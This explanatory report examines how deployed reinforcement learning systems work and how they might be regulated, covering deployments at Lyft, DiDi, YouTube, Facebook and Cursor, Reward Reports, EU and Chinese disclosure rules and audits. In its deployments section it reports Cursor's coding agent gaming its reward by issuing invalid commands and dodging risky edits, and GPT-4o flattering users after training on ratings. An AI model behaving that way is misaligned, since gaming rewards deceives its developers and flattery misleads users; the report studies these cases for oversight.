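# Regulating Deployed Reinforcement Learning Systems in High-Stakes Settings

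## How a deployed reinforcement learning system works and where it makes decisions

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to increase its total reward. It first became famous through board games and video games. Companies now also use it to choose which videos to show people, which driver to send to a passenger, what discount a hotel should offer, and whether to send a phone notification. These systems are awkward to regulate because they learn their behaviour from data, and some keep changing it after launch, as often as every few seconds. Proposed responses include compulsory documentation, outside audits, advance approval of changes, liability after harm, limits on what a system may pursue, and relying on existing law.

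### A video app, step by step

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, explain the machinery with an imaginary video app. A video starts when the user opens the app. The user can swipe to skip it, and if they watch to the end another one begins. Choosing the next video is the system's action. The state is the information behind that choice, here the record of what this user has watched and skipped. The reward is the number the engineers want to see grow, say minutes watched. A decision rule links the two ends: it takes in a state and gives out an action. (RL papers call the decision rule a "policy", which has nothing to do with public policy.)

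An engineer could write the decision rule by hand, for instance "show recent videos on the topic this user most often watches to the end". The user might then get bored, and would never see a new topic. With RL, the engineer specifies the reward and the general form of the rule, and the system learns the rest by trial and error. It shows videos, records how many minutes the user watches, and shifts towards the choices that led to more viewing. To learn this way, it must sometimes show a video whose result it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration. Some users therefore receive a choice made partly to collect data.

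Engineers usually want the system to account for rewards beyond the next few minutes, and the standard way to do this is with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on, so the system maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ by imagining that the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The system's horizon, or how many steps of reward it effectively considers, is then about 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 0 gives a horizon of one step, and 0.9 gives about ten. A system with a horizon of one is a contextual bandit, which chooses each action for the current case and ignores its effect on later cases.

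The horizon can change which action a system chooses. Suppose a system is choosing between two videos. Video A yields 5 minutes of viewing now and doesn't change the user's habits. Video B yields 4 minutes now but starts a habit that leads the user to watch 8 minutes at every later step. With a discount factor of 0, the system compares only the 5 minutes with the 4 and picks A. With a discount factor of 0.9, showing A at every step gives a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 minutes. Showing B now and getting 8 minutes at every later step gives 4 + 0.9 × 8/(1 − 0.9) = 4 + 72 = 76, so the system picks B.

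The habit can form if the system learns only that users who have seen B spend more minutes afterwards. Nobody at the firm has to intend it, and the system needs no concept of a habit. The reward for eight minutes of use is also the same whether the user is enjoying it or acting compulsively.

In this example, the switch from A to B comes at a discount factor of 0.25, and real systems often use much higher ones. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports a factor of 0.5 for a system that ranks new products day by day on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, 0.99 for daily pricing on its sister site Tmall, and 0.9998 for minute-by-minute advertising bids at Meta. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, those are horizons of two days, a hundred days and about three and a half days. The 0.25 threshold depends on the example's invented numbers. The arithmetic shows only that the incentive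 exists, and evidence is needed to determine whether real feeds form such habits.

### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three loops through which a system and its surroundings act on each other. The fastest is control feedback. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and reads the temperature again, all without changing its rule. In the video app, a user skips a cooking video and the app shows one about football next.

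Behavioural feedback changes the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A smart thermostat measures how steady it has kept the room's temperature and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace. A video app finds that showing football after a user skipped a cooking video led to more viewing time than it had estimated, and makes that sequence more likely for similar users.

Exo-feedback occurs when the world outside a system's design changes in response to the system. For example, video makers notice what the feed promotes and turn to outrage or conspiracy, and smart thermostats in thousands of homes change the load on the electricity grid. The system then operates under different conditions from those it learned in, partly because of its own actions, and nothing in its state or reward records that connection.

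The system optimises the habit from Video B if its state holds enough viewing history to reveal the habit and its horizon is long enough to count the benefits. If the designers leave the habit out, it can still form as exo-feedback that nobody measures. For example, if Video B had yielded 6 minutes immediately, a system with a discount factor of 0 would also have created the habit, by accident. A shorter horizon removes the incentive to change people but doesn't guarantee that they stay unchanged.

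### When a prediction model behaves like RL

Many feeds use only prediction. A model forecasts how long a user will watch each video, and the software shows the one with the highest forecast, without trying to maximise a long-run total. But the firm retrains the model on new records, which are largely users' responses to videos selected using the previous model. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a model retrained this way can produce behavioural feedback and exo-feedback just as an RL system does.

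*How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), an essay in the machine-learning newsletter Interconnects, describes the feedback loop created by retraining a deployed model. A model serves a large number of users, and hours or weeks later the firm trains the next model on their responses. A longer wait between versions gives each model more time to influence the data used to train the next one. The essay gives the example of a subscription business that tunes its emails to win back customers who are about to leave. The new style works on those customers but irritates the loyal ones, who become the next group about to leave.

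In the two-video example, suppose the model pools all plays of each video and has no data on which viewers have the habit. People first find Video B through a search or a friend's link. First-time viewers watch it for 4 minutes on average, and habitual viewers watch for 8. Once habitual viewers account for more than a quarter of the plays, the average passes 5 minutes, the forecast for B overtakes the forecast for A, and the software begins showing B to everybody. That creates more habitual viewers, and the next round of data seems to confirm the choice. The firm gets roughly the same result as it would have with a long-horizon RL system, even though nothing in its code refers to the future.

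Unlike this system, an RL system explores: it tries out different actions and can discover openings of this kind, whereas the loop here never starts if Video B doesn't get its early plays. Still, a legal definition that required an RL algorithm would miss much of the conduct that worries people. Gilbert and colleagues call the wider practice "human-driven RL", in which engineers make by hand the updates that an algorithm would otherwise make.

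### Frozen and continually learning systems

A deployed system is frozen if its decision rule stays fixed during use, and continually learning if the rule keeps changing with data gathered in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should never stop learning, but describe freezing as the historical norm. AlphaGo, for example, trained extensively before it played and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a fixed rule.

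Freezing a system stops behavioural feedback but leaves the other two loops running. A frozen video feed still reacts to every skip, and video makers still adapt to it. Frozen systems can also be hard to distinguish from learning ones in practice, because firms replace them. If a firm replaces a fixed rule each day with one trained on that day's data, the system is in effect still learning. How often the rule changes, and on whose data, is more informative than whether the system is called frozen.

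### Documented deployments

Rawat searched for RL systems that firms had deployed outside games, robotics and language model training, and found few, of which even fewer were adequately documented. In most of the cases on record, RL sets one narrow quantity inside a larger system that the firm already trusted.

Every few seconds, the American ride-hailing company Lyft computes the best set of pairs between waiting riders and free drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023), written almost entirely by current or former Lyft staff, explains how the company came to use RL to score each possible pair. The system keeps a running estimate of what a free driver at a given place and hour will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am makes $300 and another makes $150, the estimate for that place and hour is their average, $225. A pair's score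 is the trip's fare, plus the estimate for the destination at the time of arrival, minus the estimate for the start. Suppose the estimate for San Francisco forty minutes later is $200. A $45 trip there then scores 45 + 200 − 225 = $20, leaving aside discounting and cancellations. A trip with a higher fare could score lower if it ended in an empty suburb, where the driver would be expected to earn less afterward.

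After each round, the system moves its estimate slightly towards what it just observed, which is the fare plus the value of the driver's new location. When Miami ran short of drivers around New Year's Eve, the estimates there rose and later fell back without anyone adjusting them. The engineers chose not to use deep neural networks to make these estimates because they considered them not transparent enough for such a critical component.

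Lyft tested the new method by switching it on and off for whole regions over a month in 2021. It could not test the method on half its riders because both halves draw on the same pool of drivers. Requests that found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimates that this adds more than $30 million a year in revenue, and it adopted the method everywhere later in 2021. The on-off comparison is good evidence for the first three figures, but the revenue figure is a projection. The published outcomes include no direct measure of driver pay, although the system is designed to maximise driver earnings.

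DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, handles tens of millions of matches a day using much the same idea, feeding learned driver values into a conventional matching program every two seconds. Rawat summarises a two-week test in five cities that alternated the old and new methods every three hours. Driver income was 1.342% higher on average under the new method, but the change ranged from a rise of almost 2% in one large city to a fall of 0.7% in one of the small ones. The fall may be due to chance, but the average alone gives little information about who loses.

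YouTube's documented use of RL covers one component of its recommender. In work that Google researchers published in 2019, an RL system nominated candidate videos from a catalogue of millions, alongside other systems, and a separate model built the page that the user saw. The RL system learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, so its data over-represented the videos they favoured. To correct for this, the engineers weighted each recorded choice by the probability that the RL system would make it, divided by the probability that the earlier recommender would. A further correction, which accounted for the system picking a set of videos at a time, raised watch time by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. Rawat notes that the experiments never isolated the effect of looking ahead, so the gain may have come entirely from handling biased records better.

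At Facebook, RL decides whether to send or drop a notification. The system estimates the long-run value of each option, and the larger the gap in favour of sending, the more likely it is to send. It replaced a prediction model for some notifications because that model could not capture value that arrives long after the message. Rawat reports that activity and what Facebook counts as meaningful interactions rose, but does not say by how much. *Horizon* (2018), Facebook's paper on the underlying platform, reports that RL also cut data consumption in 360-degree video without harming the viewing experience.

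Before training begins, a tool in that platform checks past records to see whether the system's actions change anything about later states that also predicts reward. If they don't, a contextual bandit is enough. Facebook therefore had a standard way to check whether its notifications affected what later happened to the user, and a regulator might reasonably ask to see the results.

RL also sets prices. In July 2018, Tmall began field experiments in which RL priced thousands of real products. A budget hotel chain in China used RL to choose the average discount for each night, while an ordinary optimiser divided the rooms among types of customer. In five Shanghai hotels in 2015, revenue per available room rose by 11.8% relative to a weighted combination of comparable hotels, and the chain adopted the system. The sample was small, and most other recorded gains are far smaller. Rawat puts the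 typical improvement over an established method at one or two per cent.

Software assistants now have some of the fastest learning loops. Cursor, a code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports more than 400 million requests a day and gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the system should show one only when p exceeds 0.25. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often.

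Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code on its own, and Composer learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training process originally discarded any attempt containing an invalid command. Composer therefore learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers caught both problems and changed the reward.

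Chat assistants learn from ratings in a similar way, though usually before release. The developer has the model write responses, scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the model to favour the higher-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals behind GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated version, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

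Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The rule was frozen at release, so the problem came from a single round of training on a poorly balanced reward, not from continual learning.

The systems differ widely in how often their decision rules are replaced. The intervals below come from Azagirre and colleagues for Lyft, from Cursor and OpenAI for their own products, and from Rawat for the rest.

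| System | Reward | How often the learned rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft matching | Driver's fares | Every few seconds |
| DiDi dispatch | Driver's fares, allowing for cancellations | Every ten seconds |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted suggestions, less a penalty for rejected ones | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Signals drawn from users' responses to its work | As often as every five hours |
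| Facebook notifications | Weighted activity and interactions, less a charge for sending | Daily |
| YouTube candidate videos | Watch time over the next 4 to 10 hours | Continuous training on data less than a day old |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Several signals, including user ratings from April 2025 | Five major updates in its first year |

Almost all of this evidence comes from the firms themselves, which have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the reported gains probably overstate how well RL works. There is also little evidence from the settings where the stakes are highest. Rawat found no confirmed deployment in healthcare, and the survey lists no confirmed system that allocates inspections, probably because experimenting on live decisions in such settings is expensive and unsafe. Gazi and colleagues point to recent clinical trials of phone apps in which RL decides when to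 send someone a health prompt, using signals such as heart rate or reported stress. These trials take place under research conditions rather than in routine care.

### What firms do not disclose

Outside the documented cases, whether a system uses RL is mostly a guess. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the large social media sites relied mainly on ordinary prediction models adapted to viewing histories, with a push inside Google towards RL. The published YouTube work describes one component as it stood in 2019, not how the whole feed operates now. The Interconnects essay's suspicion that RL is used there rests partly on unfamiliar videos coming and going in the feed without explanation. This looks like exploration, but a simple rule that mixes in random videos could equally produce it.

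Even close technical study may not reveal what a system is optimised for. In 2022 Parth Thakkar worked out that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, ran its suggestions through a small filter model with eleven inputs and suppressed those that scored below 15%. The engineers at Cursor, who build a competing product, could still only guess what outcome the filter had learned to predict. Such gaps are part of the case for Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues want firms to keep as running records of what a system optimises.

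These features create several problems for public policy. The behaviour a regulator examines may change within a month, or even an hour. A reward can omit something that matters, as it did with GPT-4o, and training will then push the system to exploit the omission. A system with a long enough horizon can earn more reward by changing its users, though researchers disagree about how much this happens in practice. Systems can also interfere with one another. An RL bidding system at Alibaba raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% for ten advertisers with no keywords in common, but by only 6% when a thousand advertisers competed. Responsibility is also unclear. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a person who starts watching violent extremist videos and a system that learns to recommend nothing else. They ask who is responsible for that feed when the viewer's clicks trained the system and the firm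 chose the reward.

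## The case for documenting what a system is rewarded for

Outsiders can rarely see the reward a firm has chosen, or its reasons for choosing it. Gilbert and colleagues want firms to write both down before launch, in a Reward Report. They argue that the main risks of RL enter early, when engineers specify the task: what the system observes, what it can do, what earns reward and how far ahead rewards count. A regulator worried that an ordinary prediction model scores loan applicants unfairly can collect the scores and check them. But by the time a regulator inspects the results of an RL system, drivers or video makers may already have adapted to it.

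RL systems and prediction models differ in degree. Somebody also chooses the target of a prediction model, as the white paper acknowledges. But engineers who work with predictions often decide by hand how to act on them and when to change their approach, so they have a chance to notice problems. RL automates much of that judgement, so managers, courts and regulators have to supply it from outside. Gilbert and colleagues would also use the same document for prediction models that firms keep retraining.

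### Four design choices and their risks

The white paper ties a risk to each of four choices, starting with the horizon, which is how far ahead the system plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, which can provoke other drivers and cause accidents. Gilbert and colleagues call the risk "inappropriate flow", an idea they borrow from Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. A system that plans further ahead needs information from more areas of life, and some of it may pass between people or institutions that would not normally share it. The car example illustrates a badly chosen horizon better than it illustrates misplaced information, and they leave a fuller account to later work.

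Defining a reward creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a system collects the reward without doing the intended task. Suppose engineers want a robot to get through a maze, and at every step they reward it with minus the squared distance to the goal, so that it receives −9 at three metres and −1 at one metre. If nothing stops the robot from leaving the maze, it may learn to go around the outside. Engineers can look for such problems by removing one part of the reward at a time and seeing how the behaviour changes. The white paper also recommends measuring behaviour that the reward leaves out.

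Engineers prune information when they leave out things the system could have observed, usually because a simpler system is easier to train. At a four-way stop, a self-driving car might track only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' gaze, drivers' hand signals and horns. This is awkward for pedestrians unless the street changes to suit the car. Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, suggested that firms should work with governments to "ask people to be lawful and considerate". The white paper calls this risk regulatory capture, a term that usually describes an agency serving the industry it oversees. Here, the worry is that once one firm's cars fill a city, its choice of sensors determines how everybody uses the road, and agencies have a reason to redesign streets around it.

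When multiple agents are trained in one environment, efforts to control a metric can backfire once others respond to them strategically, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Gilbert and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss. They want designers to show that such losses cannot spread, and to describe the simulations used to train the agents. A Reward Report would also have needed to document how well each agent can adapt to the others, which Gilbert and colleagues concede was beyond the theory of the time.

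The evidence for these pairings is uneven. Reward hacking has happened in commercial products; for example, Cursor's coding agent learned to issue invalid commands. The car examples are hypothetical, and the white paper presents the flash crash only as a precursor to what learning agents might do.

### What a Reward Report contains

Reward Reports build on two earlier kinds of document. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed, gives a trained model's recommended use, scores on core metrics and known ethical problems. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, describes what a dataset contains and how and why it was collected. Developers typically complete both when they finish the model or dataset. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the white paper, observes in Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* that nobody then updates them when the model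 becomes part of a system that keeps changing. A Reward Report describes the optimisation problem, and developers start it before launch and update it while the system runs.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the template into six parts.

| Part | What the designer records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward applies and whom to contact |
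| Optimisation intent | The goal and horizon, why the task needs a learning system, what the reward counts, what the firm monitors without rewarding, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How engineers built and measured the reward, what the system observes, and how often it retrains |
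| Evaluation | How the designer tested the system, what standards it must meet, and how well the tests predict behaviour in use |
| System maintenance | When the designer will revisit the report, which events force an earlier revision, and a log of changes |

The later paper shows the template at work in an imagined deployment of Project Flow, a research platform for traffic control, at a freeway exit in Oakland, California. An RL controller recommends lanes and acceleration to automated cars, so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The reward at each step is

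r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

where 25 metres per second is the desired speed, v is the actual speed of the traffic, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between automated car i and the vehicle in front. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second, and one automated car follows half a second behind another vehicle while the rest keep at least a second's distance, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05 = 19.95. The formula takes no account of which vehicles use the exit or where the others go.

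In the story, the state transport department launches the system in January 2021 and agrees to review it with the cities of Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks. By February, it is performing worse than it did in simulation. The engineers consider adjusting the simulated human drivers, but the drivers' behaviour matches real traffic data from 2019, so the engineers lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres instead. The report records the rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it. If the new version also performs poorly, the next engineer knows what to reconsider, and a regulator can see that the designers had a choice.

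In April, officials note in the change log that the controller is holding back diesel vehicles near the exit. They start monitoring this but leave the reward unchanged because accidents and driver complaints have not risen. In June, people in nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on residential streets. The cities call an emergency meeting, and officials use the log to trace the traffic back to the controller. Update triggers are meant to force a review like this between scheduled ones. The triggers listed for Project Flow include collisions, near misses, security breaches and differences between an earlier report and what the system does on the road.

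This invented case also shows a weakness, since the log contained the crucial fact for ten weeks before anyone acted on it. The controller could not have corrected itself, because its discount factor of 0.999, at five steps a second, gives it a horizon of about 200 seconds. Only people reading the log could connect its behaviour with an effect that took months to appear.

The reviews also happen to match the system's six-week retraining schedule. A system like Cursor Tab, which changes every couple of hours, would need a log of changes to the reward and notable shifts in behaviour, since nobody could write an entry for every update.

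### A real example: BlenderBot 3

The later paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve with user feedback. The researchers completed the report themselves, with help from Meta's team.

Gilbert and colleagues list three possible goals under optimisation intent: keeping up a conversation in real time, learning from users' feedback, or some sustainable mixture of the two within safety limits. They add that Meta could change the priorities after launch. The performance metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, plus automatic judgements of whether a message is safe and whether a user is hostile. But under implementation, they describe the reward as minimising safety risk and don't explain how votes affect it, so a reader cannot tell what number, if any, the whole system is supposed to increase.

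In the evaluation, paid testers rated BlenderBot 3 above its predecessors, and the largest version scored 64.8% for good responses. After launch, users reacted positively only 4% of the time and flagged just over 1% of responses as off-topic. The researchers suspect that people vote only on exceptionally good or bad messages. If so, the chatbot could be much worse than its complaint rate suggests, and Meta would be retraining it on a distorted sample. The testers' conversations had only 15 messages, so the testers may also have missed problems that appear in longer conversations.

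The system maintenance section is nearly empty. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model, and its team had not specified any event that would trigger a review. The researchers could only guess that a scandal might trigger one, like the scandal over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users tricked into producing offensive remarks. The change log had no updates to record by January 2023, and the field about how Meta measured the reward is blank. The exercise raised good questions that a model card would not have raised, but it worked least well in the parts that distinguish a Reward Report from a model card, because those depend on plans that only Meta could supply.

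### Pairing feedback with branches of law

Gilbert and colleagues expect courts and agencies to use the reports. Drawing mostly on American examples, they match each of the three kinds of feedback with a branch of law: control feedback with antitrust, behavioural feedback with liability, and exo-feedback with administrative law.

Antitrust law limits what firms can do with market power. The white paper argues that a system built to control its surroundings may end up controlling a market, as a self-driving fleet might if it managed traffic across a whole city. Regulators could then treat the fleet as a common carrier, which must serve everyone on fair terms. Under the "rule of reason", American courts weigh a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. The reports could also help there, because a list of rejected designs might show that the firm had a less restrictive option.

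That would be a sensible use of the document, but the pairing relies on two different meanings of "control". One is feedback control, which a thermostat has without any market power. The other is market power, which a dominant platform has whatever software it runs. Behavioural feedback can also raise antitrust questions, for instance if a pricing system learns not to undercut its rivals.

A dated record of what a system is rewarded for could help a court decide who should have foreseen a harm. When a system keeps learning after release, it is hard to separate what its makers designed from what it picked up later. Suppose a fleet of cars learns to game the traffic lights in a residential neighbourhood. The record would help to show whether the designers failed to document the behaviour, the city admitted the fleet despite a warning, or the fleet's managers concealed the report. Systems that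 stop learning before release can also injure people, so liability doesn't depend on behavioural feedback.

Administrative law governs public agencies, and Gilbert and colleagues see it as a counterpart to exo-feedback because agencies deal with developments that lawmakers did not anticipate. The comparison fits when a public body hands a decision to an RL system, such as which businesses to close during a pandemic. The white paper also endorses a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to treat some vendors' systems as if the government were acting, but the resulting limits would come from constitutional law. Administrative law is of little use when video makers produce more outrage because a private company's feed promotes it, since no agency has made a decision.

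The scheme also assigns no branch of law to inappropriate flow, though privacy law seems the obvious candidate. It is a better guide to who might read a Reward Report than to which law applies.

### Disclosure that the law already requires

The European Union already requires platforms to explain their recommenders. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe the Digital Services Act (DSA) as the first supranational regulation to address the transparency and controllability of these systems. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. Platforms must explain why a user sees certain items and name the most significant criteria. According to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic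 transparency under the DSA*, they must also explain the parameters' relative importance but need not list every parameter, and search engines are exempt. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the article does not apply only to the very large platforms that have the heaviest duties under the DSA.

MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, is a convenient comparison because the later paper includes a Reward Report for it. The site scores each film as 0.9 times its rank by predicted rating plus 0.1 times its rank by recent popularity, where ranks go from 0 to 1. A film with the highest predicted rating but the lowest recent popularity scores 0.9. A film with the highest recent popularity but a middling predicted rating, ranked at 0.5, scores 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55.

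To satisfy Article 27, a site like this would name the two parameters, explain that predicted rating has far more weight than popularity, and mention that users can choose between recommendation models. The Reward Report adds that the site has a horizon of one step, that popularity was added to the formula only in version 4.0, and that the operators adopted the mixture because evidence showed it pleased users. It also records that they monitor monthly active users without trying to increase the number.

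On a commercial feed, these extra facts could matter much more. Typical parameters, such as watch history and location, are things the system observes. A platform can list them accurately without revealing whether the system is maximising minutes watched today or visits over the next year. A regulator might argue that the duty to explain relative importance extends to the reward, since the reward makes one parameter matter more than another, but the wording does not mention the reward. Platforms also disagree on what "plain and intelligible language" means. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that Pinterest takes it to exclude acronyms and technical terms, while TikTok takes it to mean writing for a general audience with varying technical skill.

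China's algorithm filing system appears to require more. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, explain that companies must give written answers about their design choices, including a section on risks and their prevention and a security self-assessment. But Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined a filing about the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what it said. Sheehan and Du saw a partly disclosed version, so the authorities may have received more detail. Mehta and colleagues think the form leads to vague answers because it doesn't make clear which technical details matter or how companies should connect them to social effects.

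### Adoption and objections

Reward Reports seem to be used mainly by the researchers who devised them. The project's website names no firm or agency that uses them and says many questions remain about how to apply them to different systems. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) describes a workshop at Brown University where participants drafted their own reports. A company could keep a similar record without announcing it, so private use is hard to rule out. The white paper proposed broader use, with agencies building the reports into existing technical assessments and eventually certifying RL systems in safety-critical settings.

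Uptake has likely been slow partly because nobody is required to write this documentation. In his Hugging Face piece, Lambert says that largely unregulated companies hold powerful RL systems, so the burden of documenting them "falls on the public". BlenderBot 3 shows how little the public can do, even when a company cooperates. Firms may also have a reason to stay silent, since a document that makes harm foreseeable could help someone suing them. A legal duty would address both problems by putting every competitor in the same position, but it would need an agency to enforce it, which makes the proposal less modest than it first looks.

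Firms can also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, Lambert welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish a description of how its models should behave. Although he co-invented Reward Reports, he thought the risk and complexity of releasing reward models, the learned scoring systems used in training, would outweigh the benefit to the few researchers able to study them. Contracts with suppliers often cover the data behind these models. The best reply is that a firm can describe what its reward counts, and why, without releasing the reward model, and can give a regulator the sensitive details in confidence. Civil society groups, which the white paper lists among the main readers, would then see less.

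Reward Reports could also become a formality. Mehta and colleagues argue that model cards and algorithmic impact assessments repeat the flaws of the environmental impact statements that American agencies have had to prepare under a 1970 law. Officials often ended up using these statements to justify projects. Canada's algorithmic impact assessment seems open to the same problem, with yes-or-no questions such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high. Mehta and colleagues offer Reward Reports as a possible remedy, but a firm could fill one in just as mechanically. The environmental law also required agencies to answer every public comment, which opened up decisions they had previously made in private. One statement from 2020 drew about 59,000 comments.

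A similar duty could make a Reward Report harder to treat as paperwork, if someone has the staff to read the replies. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) likewise argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them. Mehta and colleagues, one of whom helped to invent Reward Reports, also admit that the template does not track performance on key metrics over time. They suggest adding organised user feedback and standard tests modelled on a benchmark for language models. That benchmark covers seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and toxicity, so a video feed or a dispatch system would need a different set.

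The most serious objection is that a stated reward may reveal little about what a system has learned. Behaviour also depends on the data and the surroundings, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI post acknowledges that these are so intertwined with the decision rule that engineers struggle to trace a failure to its cause. Publishing code, as X has done for its feed, doesn't solve this. The template therefore includes observed behaviour as well as the reward, but the quality of those entries depends on how well the firm monitors the system.

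A regulator who knows a system's reward and horizon can still work out which behaviors to check for. In the earlier example of the two videos, the system can gain by building a viewing habit if its discount factor is above 0.25. To find out whether it has learned to do so, the regulator would have to examine what the system shows people and how they respond.

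## The case for risk assessments and outside audits

A Reward Report records what a firm meant its system to do. Supporters of outside audits argue that somebody independent must also examine what the system does to its users, because the firm may not have looked for harm, or may have found some and not disclosed it. Lawsuits in the United States suggest that firms sometimes withhold such findings. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares internal documents released in those lawsuits with the risk reports that TikTok and Meta publish in Europe.

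TikTok's European reports list tools that help young users limit their screen time. According to the court documents, TikTok's leadership initially insisted that these tools not cut use by more than 5%. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent over 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5% cut would save them about 12 minutes and leave almost four hours. TikTok then ran A/B tests, which give a new feature to some randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Minors' use fell by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. TikTok therefore had a fair idea of the tools' effect, but its European reports give few details about whether they work.

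Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs, some predate TikTok's current safety features, and the companies have not yet had a full chance to answer them. Some of the figures also conflict. According to one expert report, nearly 9 million American minors use TikTok for more than 3.5 hours a day, while according to another, 10 million users, presumably also American minors, use it for more than six. The documents are better evidence that TikTok measures these things than of how much harm it has caused.

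### Four ways to examine a feed

Audits differ mainly in the access they need.

| Kind of audit | Access needed | What it can reveal about a sequence of videos | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | An ordinary sign-up | What the feed shows a viewer who behaves in a chosen way | How many real people get such a feed, and how it affects them |
| Donated data | Users' agreement to share their histories | What real people saw, in order | People who don't volunteer |
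| Code and logs | The firm's software and records | What every user saw, and what the system was built to increase | Whether the feed changed a user's mood or followed it |
| Experiments inside the platform | The power to change the feed for randomly chosen users | What the feed causes | Effects that take longer than the experiment, or that nobody measures |

Harm that builds up over a sequence is easy to miss in totals. Suppose ten people watch 100 videos each, and 100 of those 1,000 videos are about extreme dieting. There may be little to worry about if everyone sees ten of them, but if one person sees all 100, that person has a serious problem, even though the total is the same. An auditor can tell these cases apart with any of the four methods, provided they record what each user saw and in what order.

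Test accounts are the cheapest way to audit a feed from outside, and they need no help from the firm. Amnesty International used them to study TikTok. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, says that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This shows that the feed can do this but not how often it happens, because the researchers decide how the account behaves, and a real teenager with mixed interests might get a more varied feed. Test accounts also can't show how the feed affects a user's mood.

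Real users can donate their data to researchers, because EU data protection law lets them obtain a copy of what a firm holds on them. Researchers can also ask these volunteers how they have been feeling. But if unhappy teenagers watch more unhappy videos, the videos could be causing the unhappiness, or the teenagers could be looking for videos that match their mood. Full access to the firm's logs removes the need for volunteers but does not solve this problem.

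Of the four methods, only experiments can reliably show that a sequence caused harm. If a platform limits repetition for half its users, chosen at random, and those users feel better after three months than the other half, the limit is very likely the reason. But an experiment has to last as long as the harm takes to develop.

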